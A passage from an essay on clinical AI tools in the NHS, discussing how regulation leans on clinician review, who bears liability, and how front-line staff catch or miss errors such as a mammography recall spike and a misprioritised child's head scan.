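Regulators also rely on human review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* reports that some AI scribes are not medical devices under current UK rules if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Earlier NHS England guidance said that a scribe that used generative AI to summarise would probably count as a device. The clinician's review therefore helps justify lighter regulation, although nobody has measured how many errors clinicians catch when they review the output of current scribes.

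Legal liability doesn't necessarily fall on the clinician alone, as NHS England warns hospitals that they may still be liable for claims arising from AI. But this only partly addresses the critics' concern, because a hospital that is liable to the patient can still discipline the nurse who approved the output.

Defenders of human review say that staff notice things that monitoring misses. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of the Rush health system in Chicago, told Becker's that AI can go wrong gradually, and that front-line staff need to have their "spidey sense turned on all the time". Hart's refusal to give fluid is a good example. The Royal College describes another, in which a clinical team noticed that a mammography system's AI was recommending recall for nearly half of all patients after a routine upgrade, three times the previous rate.

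But that change was very large, and a rise from 16% to 18% would have been much harder to notice. Staff are a useful check on output that contradicts what they can see, such as a low score for a visibly ill patient, but a poor one on an alert that never fires or a slow decline spread across many wards. A hospital can reasonably ask nurses to report the first kind of error, but it has to monitor for the second kind itself and shouldn't blame nurses for missing it.

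Even staff who see a problem may stay silent because they expect the tool to deal with it. In an illustrative case from the Royal College, a radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's head scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming the AI will move the scan up the radiologist's list. The tool was designed only for adults, and the report comes several hours late. The department tells staff about the tool's limits and keeps using it for adults. It also changes the reporting system so that every child's head scan goes to the top of the list.
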